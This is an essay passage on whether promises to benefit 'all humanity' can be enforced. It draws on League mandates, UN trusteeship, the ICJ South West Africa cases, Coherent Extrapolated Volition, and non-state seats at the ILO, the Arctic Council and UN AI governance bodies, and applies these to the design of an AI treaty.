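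In 1922 South African forces used aircraft against the Bondelswarts, a people in South West Africa (now Namibia) who had resisted a heavy tax on their dogs. The forces killed about a hundred people. The League of Nations' Permanent Mandates Commission criticised South Africa publicly but could not punish it or compensate the survivors. The historian Susan Pedersen, in *The Guardians* (2015), found that people in the mandates were not in general better governed than people in ordinary colonies. Supervision mattered mostly because it forced governments to defend their conduct in public.

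In 1945 the UN replaced mandates with *trusteeship*, which did more for the inhabitants. Petitioners could write directly to the Trusteeship Council and speak before it, as Julius Nyerere, later the first leader of independent Tanganyika, did in 1955. The Council also sent missions to inspect the territories, and the UN Charter set self-government or independence as the aim. By 1975, ten of the eleven trust territories had reached that aim or joined a neighbouring state. But ordinary colonies were becoming independent in the same years, so trusteeship explains only part of this.

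In the eleventh territory, in the Pacific, a petition failed to stop nuclear testing. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test spread radioactive fallout over inhabited atolls in the Marshall Islands. The islanders asked the Trusteeship Council to have the tests stopped. The Council, which included the United States, expressed regret and accepted American promises of precautions. The United States continued testing there until 1958.

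### Who could sue over South West Africa?

South Africa refused to place South West Africa under UN trusteeship and extended apartheid to it. In 1960 Ethiopia and Liberia, both former League members, asked the International Court of Justice to rule that South Africa had breached the sacred trust. The mandate let League members take disputes to court, and in 1962 the judges decided by eight votes to seven that they could hear the case.

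The judges dismissed the case on 18 July 1966. They had split seven to seven, and the president cast the deciding vote. The winning side distinguished between parts of the mandate that protected League members' own interests, such as their missionaries' freedom to work in the territory, and parts that governed South Africa's treatment of the inhabitants. It held that South Africa had owed its duties on the treatment of the inhabitants to the League as a body, so no single member had a legal right to insist on them.

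Ethiopia and Liberia answered that, with the League gone, nobody would be left to enforce the trust. The winning judges replied that a court could not invent a right to fill the gap, and that a moral ideal has legal effect only as far as the law gives it legal form. Judge Philip Jessup, dissenting, called the judgment "completely unfounded in law". The judgment left the people of South West Africa with a trust that nobody could enforce in court.

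The General Assembly reacted quickly, declaring the mandate over in October 1966. The Security Council later called South Africa's presence illegal and asked the court what the legal consequences were. In its Namibia opinion of 1971, the court advised by thirteen votes to two that South Africa had to leave. It also said that other states should not recognise South Africa's rule there, but that non-recognition must not deprive Namibians of the benefits of international cooperation. For instance, states could treat South Africa's official acts as invalid but still accept its records of births, deaths and marriages.

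The same reasoning would help people under governments that an AI treaty's parties refuse to deal with. If the parties shut Myanmar's generals out, they could still let clinics there use the project's medical AI. They would have to find a way to do this without handing the technology to the army.

South Africa ignored the opinion, and Namibia became independent only in 1990. The UN had created a Council for Namibia to act for the territory. In 1974 the Council banned anyone from taking Namibia's natural resources without its permission, and in 1987 it sued in the Netherlands over the processing of Namibian uranium. Namibia became independent before any ruling, but the lawsuit was a rare case of an official body suing on behalf of people whom the government in control of them did not represent.

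Judges have since moved away from the 1966 decision. In 1970 the International Court of Justice recognised that states owe some duties to the international community as a whole. In 2022 it confirmed that Gambia could sue Myanmar although the genocide had not injured Gambia itself. Any party to the Genocide Convention may now sue another party without having been injured, unless the state it wants to sue has opted out of the court's jurisdiction.

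### Four tests for a promise to humanity

The promises that people managed to enforce had a beneficiary a judge could identify, someone with standing to complain, and a body that could order a remedy. Beneficiaries who could not act for themselves also needed a guardian who did not answer to the governments that made the promise.

| Promise | Who benefits | Who can complain | Who can order a remedy | Independent guardian |
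|---|---|---|---|---|
| European human rights convention | Everyone within a party's jurisdiction | The person harmed, or another party | A court | Not for most people, who can sue for themselves |
| Deep seabed | Mankind as a whole | Member states, the Authority, contractors | A court with limited powers | No, states run the Authority |
| Outer space | All countries, all mankind | States, through diplomacy | Nobody | No |
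| League mandates | The inhabitants | The inhabitants, by petition only | The League Council, if its members were unanimous | Experts who could only advise |
| UN trusteeship | The inhabitants | The inhabitants, by petition only | UN bodies, mostly by recommendation | No, states ran the Council |

Suppose an AI treaty said "AI shall benefit all humanity" and nothing else on the subject. "Humanity" could mean each person or people as a whole. If it meant people as a whole, the parties could keep the promise by making the world richer on average while the Rohingya got nothing. Nobody outside the parties would have standing to complain of a breach. One party could perhaps accuse another, but if the only parties were the United States and China, each might keep quiet about the other's failures in return for the same favour.

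No court or other body could order a remedy unless the treaty gave it that power, and the order would have to come early. The International Court of Justice's order to stay Walter LaGrand's execution reached Arizona on the day he was executed. A ruling would also come too late if a superintelligence had already begun to pursue a goal nobody could change. The council running the project could call itself humanity's guardian, as the Seabed Authority's member states do, but its members would be the same governments it was supposed to watch.

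Negotiators could draft a much stronger treaty that promised every person, with or without a nationality, access to named services such as medical advice on the same terms as the parties' own citizens. Anyone refused could complain to a tribunal that could halt a new model's release until it had ruled. An ombudsman with a fixed term and guaranteed funding could bring cases for people who were in prison or did not know that anything had gone wrong. Future people would need their own guardian because they cannot complain.

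A powerful government could still ignore the tribunal, as South Africa ignored the court, or withdraw from it, as the United States did over consular cases. But a ruling against the founders would be much harder to ignore if the ombudsman held one of the encrypted shares of the model in MacAskill's design and nobody could run the model without that share.

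## Is it enough for AI to serve people who have no say?

Governments could agree that a superintelligence must give equal weight to every living person, regardless of who signed the treaty. If the AI maximized a weighted sum of everyone's welfare, the negotiators would only have to set equal weights. A Rohingya woman in a Bangladeshi camp would then count as much as the president of the United States, and she might reasonably ask what more she could have gained by taking part in the negotiations.

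A seat might even do less for a stateless person than including her in a sum of everyone's interests, where a gain to her counts even if nobody else cares about it. If votes went by population, a delegate for all recorded stateless people would cast about one vote in 1,800 and would lose whenever the other delegates had different priorities. The delegate might also be lazy or trade her interests away.

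### What people would want if they knew more

The best-known design for such an AI comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which proposed that a superintelligence should act on the wishes people would have if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. Yudkowsky co-founded the institute that later published both draft treaties.

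In his example, a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would respect his decision without helping him. Fred's *volition* is what he would choose if he knew more, and *extrapolating* it means working it out from a detailed model of his mind. The AI would do this for every living person and act where the results cohere, meaning that many people strongly agree and few strongly object. It would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If people's wishes were too unpredictable or contradictory to extrapolate, it would leave the matter open and call a programmer, or shut down.

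In a later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky proposes that the AI should prevent people from being turned into paperclips, because nearly everyone would want it to, but leave pizza toppings alone, because people will never agree on them. The proposal covers young children and uncontacted tribes who have never heard of AI. They will live in the future that the AI shapes, and ignoring living people because they are powerless seems plainly unfair.

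Rivals might accept this even if they couldn't agree on anything more specific. Yudkowsky imagines al-Qaeda programmers asking what advice they would give an atheist American Jew who was writing a superintelligence. He would ignore any advice to follow the Qur'an, so the most they could usefully ask is that he include everyone, Muslims among them. They would then have a reason to take the same advice themselves. Arbital compares this to two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron but agree on how to measure it. Agreeing on a method is easier while neither knows the result. Arbital also describes the design as much too difficult for a first attempt, but as something people could commit to now and build later. That would suit a treaty that defers the choice of alignment target.

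### A girl in Azerbaijan

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) argue in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* that everyone alive at the time should share in the benefits of superintelligence because everyone would share the risk. A girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI would be exposed to the danger that it kills everybody, so fairness, they say, requires that she receive part of the benefit if things go well.

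Including the girl might be cheap. By their figures, if the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, 5 percent of world output would pay every person on Earth $40,000 a year. Whether the rich gave 1 percent or 10 percent would then matter less than whether they gave anything. On this view, she doesn't need a delegate, because a single very powerful government could look after her if it were even slightly generous.

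### The colonists' answer

British ministers made a similar argument for taxing America. The Stamp Act of 1765 taxed colonists who elected nobody to Parliament. Thomas Whately, the Treasury official who drafted it, replied that nine-tenths of the people in Britain could not vote either. Parliament represented them all *virtually*, he said, because every member had a duty to consider the whole empire.

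Edmund Burke gave virtual representation its classic definition in 1792, as "a communion of interests" and a sympathy in feelings between people and those who act for them but whom they did not choose. He thought it could sometimes work better than elections. But he also thought it would not last unless some of the group could actually vote, and he was arguing for letting Irish Catholics do so. In 1775 he had mocked the idea that virtual representation could work for the American colonists when it had failed for the Welsh.

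The Maryland lawyer Daniel Dulany explained in 1765 why Parliament could not represent the American colonists, who did not elect it. A man in Leeds might have no vote, but a tax on him would usually also fall on neighbours who did, so voters protected him when they protected themselves. A tax on Americans did not fall on British voters, and the more the colonists paid, the less those voters had to.

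Dulany's test separates the parts of an AI treaty quite well. A farmer in Malawi and a negotiator in Washington both want AI not to kill them, so the negotiator gives the farmer virtual representation on that point. Their interests differ on how to divide wealth and whose values the AI should respect. Under MacAskill's plan, the United States would hold 52 percent of the equity, whereas if every person had equal weight, the American share would be about 4 percent. American negotiators could still choose equal weighting, but they would be giving up a large advantage to benefit people who could not punish them for keeping it.

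### Equal weight under which rule?

Negotiators who sincerely wanted equality would still have to decide who counts. Yudkowsky writes, "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." A commenter on Arbital's page lists several rules that people might defend as fair, including equal weight for everyone now living, for every creature whose wishes an AI could extrapolate, or for every human who has ever lived. Roughly 117 billion people have been born so far, so the last rule would give the living about 7 percent of the total weight. The commenter also doubts that equality among the living would keep the peace, because researchers, investors and regulators would lose much of their influence and might resist.

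Combining wishes is just as contentious. Suppose two people prefer plan X to plan Y by 1 point each, and a third prefers Y by 3 points. Y wins 3 to 2 if the designers add up the points, but X wins 2 to 1 if they first rescale the points so that each person's preference counts as 1. Both rules give everyone equal weight. Yudkowsky suggests that a strong wish held by 10 percent of humanity might counter a weak, confused one held by 60 percent. In a simple sum, the minority would have to care more than six times as much, so the result would depend on how the designers measured caring.

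Yudkowsky replies that the first rule need not be perfect, because the AI would replace it if people's extrapolated wishes favoured another. But the people included at the start would decide who joined later. Under a rule covering only citizens of the signatory states, the AI would consult only those citizens' wishes about adding stateless people. Yudkowsky also admits that 80 percent of humanity might, on reflection, choose to disenfranchise the other 20 percent. He sees no way to rule this out without the programmers imposing their own values on everyone.

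Arbital proposes a safeguard that would again give the powerful more say than others. The AI would first extrapolate everyone's wishes, then extrapolate those of the project's contributors, weighted by their contribution, and let them accept or reject the result. If they rejected it, the AI would try again, leaving out the parts of people's extrapolated wishes that would ignore everyone else if given unchecked power. The contributors would vote on that version too, and a second rejection would shut the AI down. In a project run by the United States and China, most contributors would presumably be American or Chinese. The Rohingya woman's wishes would help shape the proposal, but she would have no part in the veto.

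### Reading the wishes of people who are absent

Yudkowsky warns humans not to do to one another what he would have the AI do. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friends should accept that, because people are bad at guessing each other's deeper wishes and good at finding excuses to interfere. He would not believe a politician who claimed to follow Fred's volition while Fred protested. He thinks an AI that could model Fred's mind in detail calls for different precautions. But he also guesses that the AI would harm people by arguing with them, or even by showing its reasoning, because they should work out their own philosophies. Fred would then find it very hard to tell whether the AI had read his wishes correctly.

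In 2025 Tianyi Peng of Columbia University and colleagues tested how well current AI can stand in for people. They studied "digital twins", which are language models that receive a person's answers to hundreds of questions and then try to answer new ones as that person would. Across 19 studies of a panel of Americans, covering 164 measures, the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers averaged about 0.2. At that level, the twins' answers account for only about 4 percent of the variation between people. The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics.

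Other experiments tested groups instead of individuals. Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson (2025) asked four models to answer as members of 16 demographic groups and compared the results with answers from 3,200 people. The models often answered as outsiders imagine a group rather than as its members do, and they made the members seem too alike. Tiancheng Hu and colleagues (2025) built SimBench, a test of how well models simulate people's answers, from 20 datasets with participants around the world. The best model scored about 41 out of 100, where zero is no better than treating every answer as equally likely. Models had particular trouble simulating specific demographic groups.

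Better information helps an AI predict what people think. Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. The model reproduced their survey answers 85 percent as accurately as the participants did when they retook the survey two weeks later. But a two-hour interview is already a way of asking people what they think, so this method doesn't work for people nobody has interviewed, such as uncontacted tribes.

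Newer models probably do better on such tests, and a superintelligence might do better still, so these results count mainly against using today's models as delegates for absent people. Checking the models' predictions is a more lasting problem. Peng's team could measure the twins' errors because the humans answered the same questions, but nobody can calculate an error rate for people who haven't been surveyed. When the Rohingya stayed off the repatriation buses, officials could see that they had misjudged what the refugees would accept. An AI that relied on its own prediction of the refugees' wishes might never give them the chance to refuse, and its error might go unnoticed.

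### Well treated and still dominated

Parliament repealed the Stamp Act in March 1766. On the same day it declared that it could make laws for the colonies "in all cases whatsoever". The colonists no longer had to pay the tax, but Parliament still claimed the power to impose another whenever it liked.

The philosopher Philip Pettit calls this kind of power *domination*. One party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's life at will, even if it never does, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) applies the idea to superintelligence. Even a perfectly benevolent AI would dominate the people it governed if they had no effective way to contest its decisions.

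Rost draws on other theories of authority that support the same conclusion. David Estlund argues that knowing better than others does not make someone their boss. Thomas Christiano holds that institutions must treat people as equals in a way that those people can recognise, and a superintelligence might give people equal weight without their being able to tell. Joseph Raz's theory is more favourable to AI, because it holds that an authority can be legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do. On this view, people need only judge the authority's record, not follow its reasoning. Rost doubts that people could judge even the record of something so much more capable than they are.

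Pettit asks for equally shared control, not personal control, and voters can remove a government together. A defender of equal weight therefore cannot meet the objection by saying that one voter among eight billion controls nothing either. A better reply is that representation at the start would not prevent domination later. If a perfectly fair world parliament chose the target of an AI that nobody could afterwards correct, everyone born the next year would live under a power they could not contest. The objection therefore supports a lasting ability to correct the AI more than a seat at the founding conference. Rost thinks that institutional design alone cannot solve the problem and that new political theory is needed.

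Yudkowsky would reduce the problem in two ways. He imagines the AI enforcing a few background rules that anyone could learn, without managing the details of people's lives. He also expects people's actual votes to take over gradually as they become wise enough for their decisions to match their volitions. But the AI's model of people would determine when they had reached that point. The Covenant of the League of Nations made a similar promise to colonies whose peoples were "not yet able to stand by themselves", and the governing powers had little reason to grant them self-rule quickly.

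### Paying people who wish others harm

A rule can treat everyone equally and still favour cruel people. In 2016 Arbital suggested combining people's wishes through an imaginary parliament, in which a delegate for each person bargains over what the AI should do. The delegates must bargain as if a lottery would settle the vote, with each person equally likely to get their way, though no lottery takes place. This is meant to protect minorities, because under plain majority rule 51 percent could do anything they liked to the other 49 percent.

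Thomas Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, showed what such a lottery does when a few people sincerely want others to suffer. Suppose 99 out of 100 people want a good future, which is worth +1 to each of them, and the last person wants a future worth −*H* to each of the 99. An empty future is worth 0. If the lottery decided, the expected value for each of the 99 would be 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × *H*.

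| Harm the last man wants for each of the others (*H*) | What each of the others expects from the lottery |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 |
| 50 | 0.49 |
| 100 | −0.01 |
| 1,000 | −9.01 |

When *H* is 100, the 99 would rather have an empty future than face the lottery. Their delegates would therefore agree, if they had to, to give the last man every resource in the universe if he hurt nobody. When *H* is 1,000, they would even accept a future that was certain to be bad, as long as it was no worse than −9. Cederborg describes fanatics who want the worst possible punishment for all heretics but settle for a lesser one, which the heretics' own delegates vote for. How much the last man gained would depend on how the delegates split the benefits of a deal, but his bargaining power grows with his cruelty even though his weight is equal to everyone else's.

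One reader objected that the threat would not work if there were a limit to how bad any outcome could be. In the discussion beneath *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg answered with a milder case, in which a man wants everyone else punished but will give up the demand in exchange for extra resources. The more hateful he is, the more he gets. In the table, the threat would also halve what the others expect, even if nothing could be worse than −50.

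Yudkowsky accepted the point in a 2023 note on Arbital's page. He wrote that anyone who would not reliably notice such a flaw, possibly including himself, is not smart enough to carry out the proposal. The idea had been public for about seven years by then. Governments drafting a treaty rule for combining wishes could easily make a similar mistake and might not have seven years to find it.

Cederborg proposes that the AI ignore any preference about a person, Steve, unless the preference shows concern for Steve's well-being or Steve would approve of the AI taking it into account. In the example, this rule would remove the last man's threat. Someone would still have to decide what counts as concern, since an inquisitor may sincerely believe that punishment will save Steve's soul. But the rule would give Steve some influence over which preferences about him the AI adopts. Cederborg argues that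 an AI built simply to do what a group wants can't give Steve that influence, however well it combines the group's preferences.

### A say and a share

Someone has a *share* in an outcome if she receives part of the benefit, and a *say* over it if she has some power to shape or contest the decision. The girl in Azerbaijan would have a share if the AI's owners paid her $40,000 a year. She would have a say if she, or someone she could dismiss, had a real chance to prevent the owners from stopping the payments. Bostrom and colleagues similarly list universal benefit as a feature of a good outcome, and discuss consent, participation and accountability as features of a good process. They also warn that an extremely persuasive AI might get almost anyone to agree to almost anything, so even her signature would not prove that she had a say.

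A share seems enough when nearly everyone wants the good, people would notice if it were missing, and someone can enforce the promise. The girl doesn't need to help design a vaccine or a ban on dangerous training to benefit from it. Money works especially well because she decides how to spend it. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that most people would prefer guaranteed power over their own life to a 10 percent chance of power over ten lives. A treaty could give everyone that much control over their own affairs without giving any of them a seat.

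People need a say when they disagree about what good treatment is, when the people deciding would benefit from leaving others out, and when nobody could undo a mistake. All three conditions apply to decisions about who counts, how to combine their wishes, and who may correct the AI or switch it off. The colonists objected to having no representatives in Parliament, and a wider range of opinions among its members would not have given them any. Forethought's argument that a few hundred million voters already supply most of the useful diversity therefore does not help here. Infants and people not yet born can have a say only through someone who acts for them, but the Rohingya woman could speak for herself if anyone asked her. Governments could fairly agree on a training limit or a worldwide payment before finding a way to consult people like her, but they would have much less excuse for fixing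 a permanent alignment target.

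## What do seats for non-state groups change?

Governments could give an organisation of stateless people anything from an observer's seat to a veto. Existing institutions offer examples of nearly every level of power in between. The table lists these powers from weakest to strongest.

| Power | Example | What a group can do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attend | UN climate talks | Watch open sessions and approach delegates in the corridors | Stay when the chair closes a meeting |
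| Speak | UN Human Rights Council | Make short statements, if accredited | Make a government answer |
| Propose text | Arctic Council | Put forward agenda items and projects | Vote |
| Get a reply | European Citizens' Initiative | Oblige the European Commission to respond, with a million EU citizens' signatures | Make the Commission agree |
| Vote | International Labour Organization | Cast half the votes on a new treaty, employers and workers together | Ratify the treaty |
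| Block | International Union for Conservation of Nature | Defeat a motion, because it needs separate majorities of governments and of other members | Make governments carry out a motion |
| Sue | African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights | Complain on behalf of people whose rights a state has violated | Enforce the commission's findings |

The order is rough, because the value of a vote depends on how many other votes there are. If the fifteen-member council in the book's draft treaty added one member for refugees and stateless people, she would have one vote in sixteen. On a decision that needed two-thirds of all members, non-state groups would need eight seats to block the fifteen governments if they all voted together. A member with a single vote might therefore prefer the right to take the council to court.

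### Votes for workers and employers

The International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency, gives non-state groups more power than almost any other intergovernmental body. Under the *Constitution of the International Labour Organisation* (1919), each member state sends four delegates to a yearly conference: two for the government, one for employers and one for workers. Each delegate votes individually, so a workers' delegate can vote against her own government.

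Delegates do use this freedom. In 1963 the conference voted on whether to exclude South Africa's workers' delegate, who critics said represented only white unions. Hansard (1963), the record of the British Parliament, shows that worker delegates from Britain, Australia, New Zealand and Ireland voted to exclude him while their governments abstained.

A new labour convention needs two-thirds of the votes cast. If all 187 member states sent full delegations and everyone voted, there would be 748 votes, and a convention would need 499. Governments would have 374, so they could not adopt one alone. Employers would have 187 and would need 63 more to block a convention, which is about one in six of the government votes. On 12 June 2026 the conference adopted the first global treaty with binding labour standards for gig work by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's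 *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026).

At the International Labour Organization, workers' delegates vote on what a convention says, but each government still decides whether to ratify it. If an AI treaty copied this arrangement, refugees could help write a clause on whom the AI serves, but the US or Chinese government could still refuse to ratify the treaty.

The ILO also lets unions formally allege that a state is breaking a convention it has joined, and lets conference delegates file complaints that may lead to a commission of inquiry. In 1996, 25 worker delegates filed such a complaint over forced labour in Myanmar. Two years later, the commission reported that forced labour there was widespread and systematic, and that it fell especially heavily on minorities, including the Rohingya. The delegates could bring this complaint without a state, whereas the Rohingya had to wait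 until 2019 for a state to sue Myanmar over genocide.

Governments had a practical reason to share power with workers in 1919. *A Challenging Ménage à Trois* (La Hovary, 2015) describes strikes across Europe and fear that the Bolshevik revolution would spread, and quotes a description of the new International Labour Organization as "insurance against revolution". Workers got votes partly because they could stop the factories. Stateless people can't make a comparable threat against a data centre, but AI researchers can. If researchers formed the union that MacAskill suggests, they could demand seats for people with less leverage, though nothing would oblige them to.

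Groups with real power can also use it to obstruct. In 2012 employers disputed that ILO conventions protect a right to strike, and the resulting deadlock meant that the conference committee that examines countries' conduct reviewed no individual cases that year.

### When the government controls the union

A government could try to gain an extra vote by sending a loyal official as its "worker". The ILO's constitution requires governments to choose worker and employer delegates in agreement with the most representative organisations in their countries, where these exist. In 1922 the Permanent Court of International Justice ruled that governments did not always need the agreement of the largest union. It allowed the Netherlands to send a delegate agreed with three smaller federations that together had more members than the largest one.

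A union that thinks its government has cheated can object to the conference's Credentials Committee, which has one government, one employer and one worker member. The committee investigates and publishes its reasons, unlike the committee that decides who holds a country's seat in the UN General Assembly. The conference can then refuse a delegate by two-thirds of the votes cast. If it refuses a country's worker delegate, the employer delegate may still speak but cannot vote. A government that controlled both delegates would therefore drop from four votes to two.

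In 1945 the committee found that Argentina's government had deprived the unions of their freedom of action and their leaders. The conference expelled the Argentine workers' delegate and his adviser by 119 votes to none. It let the government's delegates stay because Argentina had signed the UN Charter.

Such expulsions are rare. La Hovary mentions only the expulsion of Myanmar's workers' delegate, apparently overlooking the Argentine case, and says the committee emphasizes universality, which means keeping every country in. When Soviet trade unionists first came in 1935, the workers' spokesman on the committee welcomed them as a step toward universality, according to *Soviet Employers in the ILO*, although their unions answered to Stalin's party.

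The committee still gets difficult cases. IndustriALL, a global federation of unions, reports that in June 2026 the committee heard questions about the legitimacy of Belarus's official delegation. Aliaksandr Yarashuk, who leads the independent Belarusian union federation BKDP, attended the conference after three and a half years in prison. After Myanmar's 2021 coup, the ILO went further and accredited no delegates from the country in 2021 or 2022, according to IUF (2022), a federation of food and farm workers' unions. This excluded the military government but also left Myanmar's workers without a vote.

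An AI treaty could copy the checks, but it would need another test of who is representative. Unions can show whom they represent by counting paying members, but nobody has a membership list of stateless people. A government that denies them papers could easily sponsor a friendly "stateless association".

### Indigenous organisations at the UN and in the Arctic

The UN Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues, which first met in 2002, has sixteen members. Governments nominate eight, and the UN's Economic and Social Council, a body of 54 states, elects them. Indigenous organisations in seven regions of the world propose candidates for the other eight seats, and the council's president, a diplomat, fills them. All sixteen members serve as individuals and try to decide by consensus. But the Forum can only make recommendations to the council and UN agencies, which are free to ignore them.

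Indigenous groups had more influence on the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which began in a working group in the 1980s. Any Indigenous organisation could speak there and suggest wording, even without UN accreditation. Drafting and negotiation took more than twenty years, and governments made the last changes. African states asked for stronger protection of countries' territorial integrity, and Indigenous representatives had to accept the revised text or risk losing the whole declaration. The General Assembly adopted the declaration, which isn't legally binding, in 2007 by 144 votes to 4.

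The Arctic Council gives Indigenous organisations seats alongside states. Its members are the eight countries with Arctic territory. Six Indigenous organisations, among them the Inuit Circumpolar Council and the Saami Council, are *Permanent Participants*. States must consult them fully, and they can propose agenda items and projects, but they have no vote. Only the eight states make decisions, by consensus. The council's founding declaration also requires that there always be fewer Permanent Participants than member states.

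Non-state groups seem to have made some difference by speaking and proposing. During negotiations on the 2001 Stockholm Convention, which restricts long-lasting toxic chemicals, Inuit representatives drew on the Arctic Council's research into contamination of people and wildlife. The treaty's preamble names Arctic Indigenous communities as particularly at risk. Many governments already wanted to restrict these chemicals, so the Inuit may have influenced the wording more than the result. The Arctic Council can't make binding law. Its eight member states have negotiated three binding agreements under its auspices, and only they are parties to them.

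### Refugees and stateless people at UNHCR

The nearest equivalent to these seats for stateless people is at UNHCR. More than a hundred governments sit on its executive committee, where refugees have no vote. In 2018 the UN's Global Compact on Refugees called for refugees to take part in the meetings that review it. About 70 of the roughly 3,000 participants at the first Global Refugee Forum in 2019 were refugees, or about 2 percent. In 2023 more than 300 of about 4,200 participants were refugees, or 7 percent. They could speak and make pledges, but the forum does not adopt binding decisions.

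In 2019, Canada put a refugee adviser in its own delegation, and other governments have since done the same. Unlike an observer, an adviser can hear private discussions and affect what a voting government says. But the Canadian government chooses the adviser and can drop anyone who embarrasses it.

The Global Alliance to End Statelessness, launched in 2024, includes organisations led by stateless people alongside governments and UN agencies. The alliance exists to promote action on statelessness, so membership gives those organisations no say in treaties on other subjects.

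Speaking for stateless people can be dangerous. Mohib Ullah, a Rohingya teacher who had organised volunteers in Bangladesh's refugee camps to record killings in Myanmar, addressed the UN Human Rights Council in 2019. Gunmen murdered him in a camp two years later. A treaty that gave the Rohingya a seat would need to protect their representative with safe passage, a residence permit in another country and perhaps the option of speaking anonymously.

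### Does access change decisions?

The political scientist Jonas Tallberg and colleagues assembled the largest body of evidence for a 2014 article, coding the rules on non-state access in 298 bodies of 50 international organisations from 1950 to 2010. Access grew in every region and policy area. Governments gave outsiders the most access where they needed their expertise or services and where more member states were democracies, and the least where they worried about sovereignty. An AI treaty would involve both a great need for expertise and serious worries about sovereignty and security, so governments might invite engineers to the technical meetings but keep other non-state groups out of the political ones.

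Influence is harder to measure than access. In a 2018 study, Tallberg and colleagues surveyed more than 400 non-governmental organisations active in five international organisations, and interviewed officials. Groups that supplied useful information in return for access tended to report more influence. But the groups rated their own influence, and officials may invite groups they already agree with. If so, that agreement would explain both the access and the apparent influence.

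In 2022, Thomas Sommerer, Tallberg and others instead measured how much 30 organisations decided each year between 1980 and 2011. Access for non-state groups was associated with more decisions where governments had given up more of their individual vetoes. This suggests that access would do little on a two-government council where each can block everything. However, the study counted decisions, and an organisation can make more of them without treating outsiders any better.

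Access may not even satisfy the groups that have it. In 2015 Hans Agné, Lisa Dellmuth and Tallberg found that organisations more involved in international bodies did not consider those bodies more democratic.

None of these studies could assign access at random, so they can't show what would have happened without it. Together with the cases, they suggest that groups can sometimes change wording or put a neglected problem on the agenda, especially when officials need their knowledge. A Rohingya organisation knows better than any ministry how an AI identity system might exclude its people from food aid, and negotiators might well listen. It would have much less to bargain with in talks about dividing power over a superintelligence.

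### Who chose the spokesman?

Most of these groups are unelected, and critics question their right to speak for others. The objection has some force even at the ILO, where unions represent workers, because fewer than one in five employees worldwide belongs to a union. In the Arctic Council, the Saami Council, a federation of Sámi associations, has a seat, but the elected Sámi parliaments of Norway, Sweden and Finland do not.

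But a delegate's claim to a seat should depend partly on who would otherwise represent the same people. For a Norwegian environmental group, that is a government Norwegians elected. Rohingya refugees in a Bangladeshi camp would have to rely on the governments of Bangladesh and Myanmar, and they can't vote out either one. A Rohingya organisation therefore needs only to represent them better than those governments do. Refugees can help keep it honest if they choose the delegate for a short term and can recall her. If the community is divided, rival organisations could share the seat.

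Money is a bigger problem for groups that only attend and speak, because any number of them can come. Kick Big Polluters Out, a campaign coalition, counted 2,456 fossil fuel lobbyists at the 2023 climate conference in Dubai, nearly eight times the 316 official Indigenous representatives. The coalition counted anyone with ties to the industry, including members of national delegations, so not all of them were there to lobby. The Arctic Council avoids this problem by reserving places for six named organisations. However, reserved seats often stay empty when groups have no travel budget, and the six organisations still struggle to find the staff to follow all the Council's working groups.

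Governments can also keep critics out. Nineteen governments sit on the UN committee that recommends organisations for consultative status, and the committee can delay an application by asking more questions. The International Dalit Solidarity Network, which campaigns against caste discrimination, waited about fifteen years while India asked it roughly a hundred questions. In December 2022 the Economic and Social Council overruled the committee and granted the network consultative status.

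A government may find it easier to take over an existing group than to block it. In November 2012 Russia's justice ministry suspended RAIPON, the association that represents the Indigenous peoples of Russia's north in the Arctic Council, over alleged faults in its charter. The other states and Permanent Participants asked for its return. It resumed work the next spring under a new president, Grigory Ledkov, a member of parliament for the ruling party. In 2022 RAIPON publicly supported the invasion of Ukraine. RAIPON formally kept its seat throughout, so checking only the organisation's name would not have revealed a problem.

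### Who can take part in the UN's AI bodies?

Non-state groups already discuss AI with governments at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that the Dialogue's first meeting, in July 2026, drew more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries and over 1,000 other organisations. The co-chairs had earlier put attendance at 2,200 people from over 100 countries, according to Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026).

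The United Nations did not admit individuals without a formal affiliation, and people from companies, universities and civil society needed a nomination letter on official letterhead. To register, everyone also had to upload a passport or national identity document, and many stateless people have neither. States that have joined the 1954 statelessness convention issue travel documents, which the organisers might have accepted. Bangladesh hasn't joined, so a Rohingya woman there could at best have watched the webcast.

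Groups that got in could attend, but their chances to speak depended on the session. The United Nations' *Draft Note on themes and structure of the Global Dialogue* set aside two and a half hours of the first day for government statements, which other participants could only follow. It set aside one hour for a plenary for all groups. A government and a non-governmental participant would co-chair the thematic discussions, where both governments and non-governmental participants could sign up to speak.

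Non-state groups also sent written proposals in advance, and civil society submitted more of them than any other group (Aneja and Gupta, *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, 2026). Across more than 1,500 submissions, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026). Hearing from non-state groups therefore brought in views that governments alone would have given less weight.

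But nobody has to answer these submissions. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the co-chairs of the next Dialogue will hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. The co-chairs must take other groups' contributions into account, but those groups cannot vote and are not entitled to reasons if governments reject their ideas. Aneja and Gupta want a formal way for evidence from affected communities to shape the Dialogue's priorities and recommendations. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five civil society coalitions complained that there were too few women and Indigenous people and little direct exchange with governments. They also asked the organisers to help participants from poorer countries get visas.

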